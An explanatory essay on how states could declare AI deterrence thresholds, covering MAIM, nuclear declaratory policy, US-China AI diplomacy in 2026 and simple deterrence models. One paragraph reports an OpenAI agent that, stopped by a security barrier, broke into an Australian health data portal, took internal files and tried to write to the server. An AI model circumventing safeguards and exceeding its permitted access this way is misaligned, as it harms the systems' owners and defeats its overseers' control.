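# How States Could Declare AI Deterrence Thresholds to Their Rivals

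## Deterrence, thresholds and declaratory policy

An AI deterrence threshold is a step in developing or using advanced AI that one state warns another not to take, under threat of a coercive response. The step might be putting AI systems in charge of designing their own successors, and the response might be sanctions, a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, a missile strike on a data centre. Declaratory policy, a term from nuclear strategy, is what a government says about when and how it would use force. For AI thresholds, it covers how a state announces them, to whom and in how much detail. The idea of deterring AI projects drew wide attention in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed that rival powers threaten sabotage to keep one another from bidding for AI dominance.

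### Threats and promises

*Grand Strategy*, a primer from the think tank Defense Priorities (McCallion, 2025), defines deterrence as using coercive means to convince an adversary not to take an aggressive action. A state can defend itself so well that an attack looks bound to fail, or threaten a punishment so heavy that even a successful attack would not seem worthwhile. Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* calls these methods by their usual names, denial and punishment. Both require the adversary to believe that the state can act and that it would.

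Compellence is the use of threats, often with some actual force, to make an adversary stop or reverse what it is already doing. When deterrence works, nothing happens, and nobody can be sure that the threat was the reason. But a state that gives in to compellence almost always does so publicly, according to an Atlantic Council analysis. This is presumably one reason governments resist it so hard.

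A householder who warns her neighbour that she will have any car blocking her drive towed is deterring him. If his car is already there and she gives him ten minutes to move it, she is compelling him. Both threats depend on a promise, which may be unspoken, to leave his car alone if the drive is clear. If he expects her to have it towed anyway, he has no reason to park elsewhere. Strategists call this promise assurance, and McCallion lists it among the requirements of deterrence.

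The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved deterrence, compellence and assurance. In September, President Kennedy publicly warned that Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues. This deterrent threat came too late, because Moscow had already decided to send them. In October, after American aircraft had photographed the launch sites, Kennedy turned to compellence, imposing a naval blockade on the island and demanding that the missiles be removed. The Soviet Union removed them in return for an assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba.

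A state making a threat about AI may not know whether it is trying to deter its rival or compel it to change course. A warning never to hand AI research over to machines is deterrence if the rival's laboratories have not begun to do so, and compellence if they are already halfway there. The rival knows which case applies, but the state issuing the warning may be guessing.

The act that triggers the response is called a threshold or red line. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a red line as a clearly communicated trigger for a response, and a threat as a credible commitment to impose a penalty through that response. In practice, governments often leave a rival to infer where the threshold lies.

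### What a state says, what it can do and what it plans

The neighbour cannot tell from the householder's warning alone whether she has a towing firm's number or would ring it. Declaratory policy has the same weakness, because a declaration alone does not show a rival whether the state can or would act on it. Arms Control Wonk's *N, FU* (2009) notes that declaratory policy consists of words and is not legally binding. Ford's *The Obama Nuclear Review* (2010) goes further and calls it the least substantive part of nuclear policy.

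Njølstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, separates American nuclear strategy into four levels. Declaratory policy consists of authoritative statements about the principles on which the United States would deploy and might use its weapons. Acquisition policy governs which weapons it develops and buys, and deployment policy governs how it actually positions its forces. Employment policy covers what it aims them at and how it plans to use them in a war. Policies at different levels can become inconsistent with one another.

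A Soviet analyst who relied on American speeches in the 1960s would have got American weapons purchases roughly right but badly misjudged the war plan. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, adopted a doctrine called assured destruction. He held that to deter Moscow, the United States had to be able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Yet the war plans stayed essentially the same from 1962 to 1968, and in 1968 the United States aimed only about 7 percent of its intercontinental missiles at cities and industry. Njolstad does not conclude that McNamara was bluffing. Destruction on that scale needed only a small part of the arsenal, and procurement did follow the new doctrine. The build-up in numbers stopped, and McNamara cancelled a warhead vehicle meant for hardened military targets.

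Plans can also exceed a country's capabilities. President Truman refused to tell his military planners how many atomic bombs the United States had, so several of their war plans listed far more targets than the country had bombs.

Some specialists want AI deterrence policy to be less specific in public than in internal plans from the start. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for the security of AI systems, and a national AI deterrence strategy ranked first in importance. The strategy would combine a largely classified internal framework with a short, deliberately less specific public statement. It is meant to protect American AI from theft and sabotage by other states, which is nearly the reverse of threatening a rival's project, but the division between a secret plan and a vaguer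 public text would be easy to apply to such threats.

Even if declarations bind governments very little, they can serve purposes other than deterring adversaries. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American statements about nuclear weapons are also meant to reassure allies and to persuade the rest of the world that the United States looks after its arsenal responsibly.

### Why a state might want to stop a rival's AI project

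One motive is fear of domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the possibility that the only state with very powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. New weapons or devastating cyberattacks might even let it escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals would then have to worry that it would use this advantage to end their existence as independent states, which the paper calls trampling.

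Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. The leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to below a disastrous level, and Patell and Guest stress how many technical conditions would have to be met. But deterrence depends more on whether states believe the advantage is possible than on whether it is. Rivals also get little reassurance from the fact that companies, rather than governments, build most advanced AI. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

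A small piece of algebra from the same paper shows how little suspicion it takes. State A is on course for a decisive advantage and has signalled that it will not abuse it. State B believes that A means this today, but sees a probability *p* that A will have turned aggressive by the time the advantage arrives. If a preventive war now would cost B an amount *c*, and being trampled would cost it *V*, then B holds back only as long as *pV* is no greater than *c*, or

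*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If B thinks being trampled would be twenty times as bad as the war, it will fight whenever it puts the probability of being trampled above 5 percent. The model makes the strong assumption that A is certain to gain its advantage. If B doubts this, it expects to lose less by waiting and has more reason to be patient.

The other motive is fear of an AI that nobody controls. An accident in a rival's laboratories could ruin everyone, whatever the rival's intentions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, puts both fears into one model and compares it with a nuclear standoff. When each side can strike back after an attack, a state that waits survives, and the case for waiting grows stronger the more destructive a war would be. In the paper's model of the AI race, waiting offers no such safety. If the leader succeeds in controlling its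 system, it dominates the follower completely, and if it fails, the follower shares the catastrophe. The model's payoffs therefore include the same contested assumption about decisive advantage, that the leader's dominance would be complete.

Neighbours who fear conquest need different assurances from those who fear an accident, because a sincere promise not to conquer anyone addresses only the first fear and excellent safety practice addresses only the second.

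Fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, raises both fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call it intelligence recursion. Research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals cannot close, and humans would have the least oversight when they most needed it to notice something going wrong. A state might therefore choose to forbid this activity rather than a level of AI performance.

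Automated AI research is no longer a remote prospect. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions by March 2028.

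OpenAI describes that future researcher as working under human supervision, so on a strict reading it would not count as recursion. It is hard to say how much supervision would rule recursion out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed disagreed over whether red lines for autonomous research could work at all. One said that the more concrete such a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

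### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. It starts from the prediction, as Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into an advantage that nobody could overcome. They also think that sabotage is feasible, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and security at most laboratories was, in their judgement in 2025, remarkably lax.

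The threatened responses form an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished system performs worse than its developers intended. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them come third, followed by physical strikes on the data centres themselves.

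Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make this ladder known in advance. A government that discovers someone tampering with its training run has to decide quickly whether this is a limited warning or the start of a war, and it is more likely to decide correctly if it already knows the steps. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece that accompanied the paper, argued that the United States must make clear that any destabilizing AI project by a rival will provoke retaliation. It predicted that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would threaten much the same if America got close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans in nearly every field.

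"Retaliation" is a slightly misleading word for what MAIM threatens, because under MAD a state answers an attack that has already happened, whereas under MAIM it would act before the rival's project succeeded. The threat works mainly by denial, since the rival gains nothing from a sabotaged project. Hendrycks and Khoja present this difference as a strength and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that MAIM could be useful even against a rival determined to continue, because threats aimed at especially risky methods, above all recursion, would give the rival a reason to choose slower and safer ones.

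A state that intends to act early must first detect its rival's project, which may be harder than detecting a nuclear test. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence, or the moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that MAIM has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack, and MIRI argues that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for successful deterrence.

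### Three choices

A government that accepted the case for a threshold would still have to decide how to declare it.

A state can communicate with a rival publicly or privately. The United States did both to settle the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador in confidence that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

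Declaratory policy can be explicit or ambiguous, and the ambiguity may concern the forbidden act, the response or both. A nuclear power that pledges no first use promises not to use its nuclear weapons unless someone uses nuclear weapons against it. One that adopts what the Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls calculated ambiguity leaves open which non-nuclear attacks might bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja see a place for ambiguity in AI deterrence too, as long as governments keep talking about how they would respond to particular developments, but they concede that a rival would learn nothing useful from a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

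A state can announce its own threshold or agree with its rival on what both will treat as intolerable.

None of these decisions settles the others, as three invented declarations show.

A declaration could be public, ambiguous and unilateral. For example, the American president could say in a speech that the United States would regard any foreign attempt to gain lasting dominance through AI as a threat to its vital interests, and would respond as it saw fit. The president would not say what counts as an attempt.

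A state could declare a threshold privately, explicitly and unilaterally. For example, a Chinese envoy could hand the American national security adviser an unsigned note. The note would state that if an American company lets AI systems design and train their successors for more than thirty days with no human approving the experiments, China will disable the data centre involved. It would also promise that China will leave American data centres alone if no company does this.

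A declared threshold can be public, explicit and negotiated. For example, Washington and Beijing could publish a joint text that defines fully automated AI research, commits each side to notify the other before beginning it, and lists the countermeasures each may take against a project the other has concealed.

The president could send the same words in a confidential letter instead of a speech. The Chinese government could read its note aloud at a press conference. Two governments could also agree in secret that some AI projects would be intolerable without writing down which, though diplomats might then be unsure what the agreement covered.

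## What governments have said about AI so far

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly threatened to respond if the other took a particular step in AI. Their leaders issued a statement on AI and nuclear weapons in 2024 and discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. Those meetings produced promises of restraint and plans for more talks. Either government may have warned the other privately, but outsiders would have no reliable way to find out.

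### Trigger, response and addressee

A government declares an AI deterrence threshold when it tells a rival state that it will respond if the rival develops or uses AI in a specified way. A law that bans a country's own companies from training certain models sets a trigger and a penalty, but it doesn't threaten a foreign government. A speech about the dangers of runaway AI may reach rivals without stating how the speaker's government would respond.

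A vague statement can still pass the test, as the invented presidential speech about lasting dominance through AI would. The test does not cover whether such a vague threat would deter anyone.

The response to a crossed threshold has to be coercive. Suppose two governments promised to telephone each other whenever an AI system caused a serious accident. No government would abandon a project to avoid a phone call, so this promise would not be a deterrence threshold, even though it has an event, a consequence and a recipient.

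Wartime threats against data centres are easy to misread, because AI can be the target of a threat without being its trigger. Suppose a country under air attack warns that it will hit data centres belonging to its enemy's technology companies unless the bombing stops. The trigger is the bombing, so the enemy could keep its data centres safe by ending the air attacks, even if it continued to train AI. The country would be declaring an AI threshold if it instead threatened to hit the data centres unless the enemy stopped using AI models there to choose bombing targets.

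### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to Malay Mail (2026). The leaders also endorsed a prudent and responsible approach to developing military AI, according to a Chinese state television report, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The two governments had held a first round of official AI talks in Geneva that May.

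No later US–China statement names a forbidden use of AI as clearly as the one by Biden and Xi. Everyone would agree that a state had broken the rule if it let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi did not threaten any response to a violation. If China discovered that the United States had automated its launch decisions, it could accuse the United States of breaking its word, and the United States would have to guess what else China might do. The discovery might well alarm China enough to provoke a response it had never announced. A rival would probably struggle to detect a violation, though, because software inside a nuclear command system is much easier to hide than a data centre.

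The rule also covers only the decision to fire, not the systems that inform the people making it. CCTV retells a September 2026 CNN report about an American patrol on the high seas, in which an intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to intercept and board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that AI had helped to write it. Humans controlled the decision throughout, but they nearly acted on the chatbot's error.

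Little followed from the Lima agreement. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (September 2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks in Beijing on 14 May 2026. Five days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* appeared, although Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails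 for AI.

The two governments' accounts of the summit differed in substance as well as timing. Both spoke of a constructive relationship of strategic stability, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the texts and concluded that they meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu calls the result a mutually useful ambiguity. That may be true of a trade summit, where each leader can go home and report a success. Such ambiguity would be much less useful in a threat, if one government thought it had stated a threshold and the other took the statement as a diplomatic courtesy.

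Xi paid a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. This time both governments published lists of what they had agreed, and the passages on AI match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". It also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and does not mention any agreement about terms.

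Trump objected that the "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" makes the intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order requiring the American government to use "super intelligence" instead, according to CCTV. The change has made that term much harder to use in a threat. In American official usage it now covers the technology in general, including systems that more than a billion people already use, as well as the future AI that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang meant by it. An American warning against developing "super intelligence" would, read literally, forbid China to have an AI industry. A Chinese official would have to work out from the context whether the warning used the older meaning.

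The leaders differed more on substance than the matching lists suggest. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, hours before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that humans must keep control of it. In the same account, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more closely on it. The White House had not published an account by the next morning, so at that point China's was the only official record of Trump's remarks on AI at the meeting.

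### The incident channel

The channel agreed in September is the most concrete result of the year's diplomacy on AI. Commentators soon compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually an encrypted telegraph link, as CCTV points out. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up that link, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly they communicated, and it was working by August.

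The AI channel is for "incidents", whereas the leaders could use the Moscow link for anything they thought urgent. The published texts do not settle what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, at talks before the summit, the American side had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as threats to national security, which would still leave each government to judge what threatens the other.

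An Australian case described by CCTV shows how difficult the judgement could be. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security barrier stopped it. On its own, it found a way into the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August, during a review, and told the Australians on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials might have seen a company's embarrassing mistake, while Chinese officials might have seen an American machine breaking into a government system. Because OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for weeks, the American government could not have warned Beijing promptly even if it had wanted to.

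It is also uncertain whether the channel was operating by the autumn. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that, as far as he understood, it was already running. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke only of an agreement to establish it.

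The channel could make a threshold safer to declare, though it is not a threshold itself because it threatens nobody. When a laboratory's training run suddenly fails, the cause may be a bug or sabotage. A government that already believes its rival is prepared to sabotage AI projects will be inclined to suspect sabotage, and a quick way of asking the rival could prevent a serious mistake. Bessent described the wider dialogue in similar terms, as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the two governments promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. That work would matter too, because a government whose data centre had been destroyed by a missile would presumably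 want to talk to the rival's military as well as its AI specialists.

### Minimum guardrails in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for super intelligence. He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, a rival cannot know what to avoid. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulations meant to control super intelligence and would not allow them.

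Bessent gave a more definite account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview in which he said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. This extends the Lima principle well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent stated it as two different rules. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

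A warship's defences might fire automatically at incoming missiles because a human would be too slow. If AI controls the guns, the rule about any military decision seems to forbid this. The rule about major actions probably allows it, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation. Neither rule defines human involvement, which could mean that the captain approves every shot or only that the captain switched the system on that morning.

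The Chinese account of the meeting does not contain the rule. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the readout carried by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither minimum guardrails nor military action. The Chinese term for super intelligence appears once, in Trump's remarks, as an area for cooperation alongside farm products and energy. Xi used "artificial intelligence", although the White House had announced two months earlier that both leaders had agreed to drop that term.

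Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately. Official readouts leave out a great deal, and Xi could plausibly have accepted a human role in major military action, given what he said in Lima. But if China later built a weapon that seemed to break the rule, Washington could cite only its own account of a private meeting. More than a week after Shenzhen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

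Bessent's account names a use of AI that both sides reject, but it contains no threat of a response. Even if Beijing endorsed it word for word, it would fail the test for the same reason as the Lima agreement. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Fear of accidents and fear of domination

Of the two fears behind AI deterrence, a rival would learn more from these statements about the fear of losing control of AI than about the fear of being dominated by a country that leads in it. Xi returned to the subject of human control in both Washington and Shenzhen, which suggests that Beijing takes the risk of uncontrolled AI seriously, or at least wants others to think so. The incident channel addresses the same concern. Neither leader promised not to use a lead in AI to dominate the other's country.

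If anything, American officials have advertised their country's lead in AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). After describing the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He rightly regards this as compatible with the agreement. An American project could keep a human in charge of every major military operation and still give the United States the kind of advantage that Patell and Guest's hypothetical State B would fight to prevent.

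Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the American and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes it very hard for them to take strong action together. Either government could still declare a threshold on its own by taking an existing principle and adding a sentence on how it would respond to a breach. Washington could repeat the Lima rule and say that it would respond to any automated Chinese launch system by sanctioning every company that helped build it. Beijing could say what it would do if an American laboratory lost control of a model.

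Beijing may have no such response in mind, or it may have one and prefer to keep it quiet, perhaps because an explicit Chinese threat would invite an American one against its own laboratories. Announcing plans to disable a data centre would be hard to reconcile with Xi's public statement in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Washington has its own reasons for caution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The president has also promised to leave super intelligence exactly where it is, and announcing which kinds of it he was prepared to attack would seem inconsistent with that promise.

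## How a declaration is meant to change a rival's decision

A declared threshold deters a rival only if the rival's government concludes that it is better off holding back than going ahead. To conclude this, the government has to know what the threat covers, expect the other side to notice and respond if it goes ahead, and believe that it will avoid the threatened response if it holds back.

### The parts of a declaration

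The invented Chinese note to the American national security adviser contains most of what a declaration needs: a trigger (thirty days of AI research without human approval), a response (disabling the data centre), an addressee (the American government) and an assurance (sparing the data centres if companies comply). It lacks an evidence standard, meaning how sure China would have to be before acting, so an American official could not tell whether China would act on one intercepted email or wait for the laboratory's own records.

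A rival can more easily obey a precise trigger, because it knows what it has to avoid. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another interviewee worried that a line drawn too early could handicap useful research. A rival would then have more reason to cross it.

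If the evidence standard is low, a rival has little chance of hiding a forbidden project but is more likely to lose a permitted one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and launch sabotage, when China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

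The response determines how much the rival stands to lose, and it does not have to target the project itself. Gekker and colleagues suggest economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences for a state that steals American AI models or attacks American AI infrastructure. Penalties like these could leave the rival worse off for pursuing a forbidden project, but the project would continue.

A state should address its declaration to someone who can stop the project. This is difficult in the United States, where private companies make many of the important decisions. The national security adviser might take a Chinese declaration seriously but still have to persuade a company's chief executive, who may think the project is safe.

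The assurance covers what happens to a rival that complies. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND argues that deterrence cannot be separated from reassurance, because leaders compare the act they are considering with the status quo. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is about discouraging attacks on AI projects, but a government deciding whether to start such a project makes the same comparison.

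### The rival's calculation

Suppose that a rival gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *C* if another state stops it. Let *p* be the probability that it is stopped (a different *p* from the one in Patell and Guest's model) and *S* the value of holding back. If the rival goes by expected value, the threat deters it when

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC* < *S*,

or equivalently when *p* > (*G* − *S*)/(*G* + *C*).

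The probability *p* is the chance that the declaring state detects the project, times the chance that it then responds, times the chance that the response works. The rival estimates all three, so a state with excellent spies gains no deterrence from them if the rival thinks they are useless.

If *G* = 100, *C* = 50 and *S* = 0, the threat deters when *p* is above 100/150, or two thirds. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If the rival puts the chance of detection at 0.9, of a response at 0.8 and of success at 0.7, each chance is fairly high, but their product, *p*, is only about 0.50. The project is still worth about 24 to the rival, so the rival goes ahead.

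A more forceful declaration could convince the rival that a response is certain, but that would raise *p* only to 0.63, because it would not help the declaring state find a hidden project or disable a well-defended one.

| What the rival believes | *p* | Expected value of the project | Deterred if *S* = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.50 | 24.4 | No |
| A response is certain | 0.63 | 5.5 | No |
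| Detection and a response are both certain | 0.70 | −5.0 | Yes |
| Original estimates, but *C* is 100 | 0.50 | −0.8 | Yes |
| *C* is 150, but the chance of a response is only 0.4 | 0.25 | 37.0 | No |

A state cannot simply threaten something worse. In the last row, tripling the penalty makes the project more attractive because the rival now doubts that anyone would impose it. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because, as Mueller notes, leaders take even a small chance of catastrophic loss seriously. If *C* were 10,000, a *p* of 1 percent would be enough to deter the rival.

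Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes raising *C* by public agreement. States would declare in advance that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should suffer a punishment more than proportionate to the advantage gained. He adds that this would show any future superintelligence how to respond to the breach that created it. Governments are unlikely to count such a response among their risks, and other states might not want to impose a huge punishment on a country that had just become far more powerful.

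The probabilities also affect one another. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, but he also points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. A rival that can deter an attack in this way has much less to fear from the threat of one. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

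### Raising the value of holding back

In the example, the declaring state could also deter the rival by making restraint worth more. Under the original estimates, any *S* above 24.4 deters the rival. If the rival is certain of a response, *S* needs to be only a little above 5.5. An assurance and a threat that are each too weak alone could therefore deter the rival together.

*S* can also be negative. Suppose Washington told Beijing not to automate AI research, and Beijing expected American laboratories to automate it anyway and use the results against China. Holding back might then be worth −40 to Beijing, and *p* would have to exceed 0.93 for Beijing to hold back. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation leading a state into a disastrous war.

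Patell and Guest explain why a promise not to exploit a lead in AI is hard to believe. A government makes the promise while other countries can still punish it for cheating, but has to keep the promise after AI may have made that punishment trivial. They call this the power shift problem. In their model, a government that was sincere when it made the promise may also have turned aggressive by then, either after an election or because domination has come within reach. Promising publicly gives a government some added reason to keep its word, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary to the country's advantage.

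More encouragingly, they argue that an assurance need not be complete. If a rival doubts it will be dominated and expects to catch up within a few years, the promise has to be only moderately believable, and only until then. Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule into its AI models' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Limits that both sides can see seem a better assurance than a promise about future intentions, because a rival can check them while it still has time to react.

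In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing the threat with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Both would also make their societies and AI infrastructure more resilient. This would remove one danger of holding back, since neither side would expect an attack. But a country that feared domination would still want to know what its rival meant to do with the finished system. Mazarr's main answer is that superintelligence will probably arrive too gradually and unevenly to give anyone absolute power.

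### If stopping costs as much as being stopped

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic objection in the March 2025 RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halted its AI development would incur "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". Since the state would lose its programme either way, it might as well continue development.

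In the calculation, this means *S* equals −*C*. The condition for deterrence becomes (1 − *p*)(*G* + *C*) < 0, which cannot hold for any *p* up to and including 1, so even a tiny chance of success makes the project worthwhile. The objection therefore defeats a threat that only takes away what the rival would otherwise have to give up.

The objection that a rival loses nothing by trying is weaker if a failed attempt would leave it worse off than not trying. A state that builds a data centre and loses it to a missile has also lost the money it spent on construction. Sanctions or damage to other assets would add to the loss. Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, even if nobody attacked it, and would have less left for research. If it also ignored demands for talks and inspections, its opponents would learn something about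 its intentions.

Their better reply is to aim threats only at especially risky methods. If China's note forbids only AI research without human approval, an American company that complies keeps its data centres and staff and continues its programme more slowly, with people approving the experiments. Suppose the slower route is worth 40. The threat then deters when *p* exceeds 0.4, as it does in the original estimates. The objection of Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr applies fully to a demand to halt AI development, but is much weaker against a demand to change how it is done.

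A narrow threshold is weak if the research it permits can give a rival nearly the same capabilities as the research it forbids. If supervised AI research turned out to be almost as fast as the forbidden kind, the rival would have little reason to cross the line, but the declaring state would gain little from that restraint.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

The calculation assumes that the declaring state has chosen the right trigger and made it understood. In the MIRI analysis *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis sets out a fuller list of what successful deterrence requires:

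1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the threshold.
2. The deterring state can monitor the threshold.
3. It can communicate the threshold clearly.
4. The rival believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the rival's potential net gains.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Monitoring corresponds to the chance of detection, willingness to the chance of a response, and ability to the chance that the response works. The comparison of costs and gains is roughly the inequality itself. Abecassis finds MAIM weak on nearly all of these points, and his main complaint is about the threshold.

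He accepts that fully automated AI research is a possible trigger but thinks it comes dangerously late, because the step from AI that writes software by itself to AI that produces a decisive weapon might be very short. A state could move the threshold back to the development of models capable of automating research, but this is hard to distinguish from other AI development. A company trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also improve its model's ability to do AI research. The company may not know how capable the model will be until it has trained it, and later adjustments can make it more capable. A foreign government has to judge from a distance whether such a project will cross the threshold.

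Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that threats of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other assets until the rival let inspectors in, though this would closely resemble blackmail.

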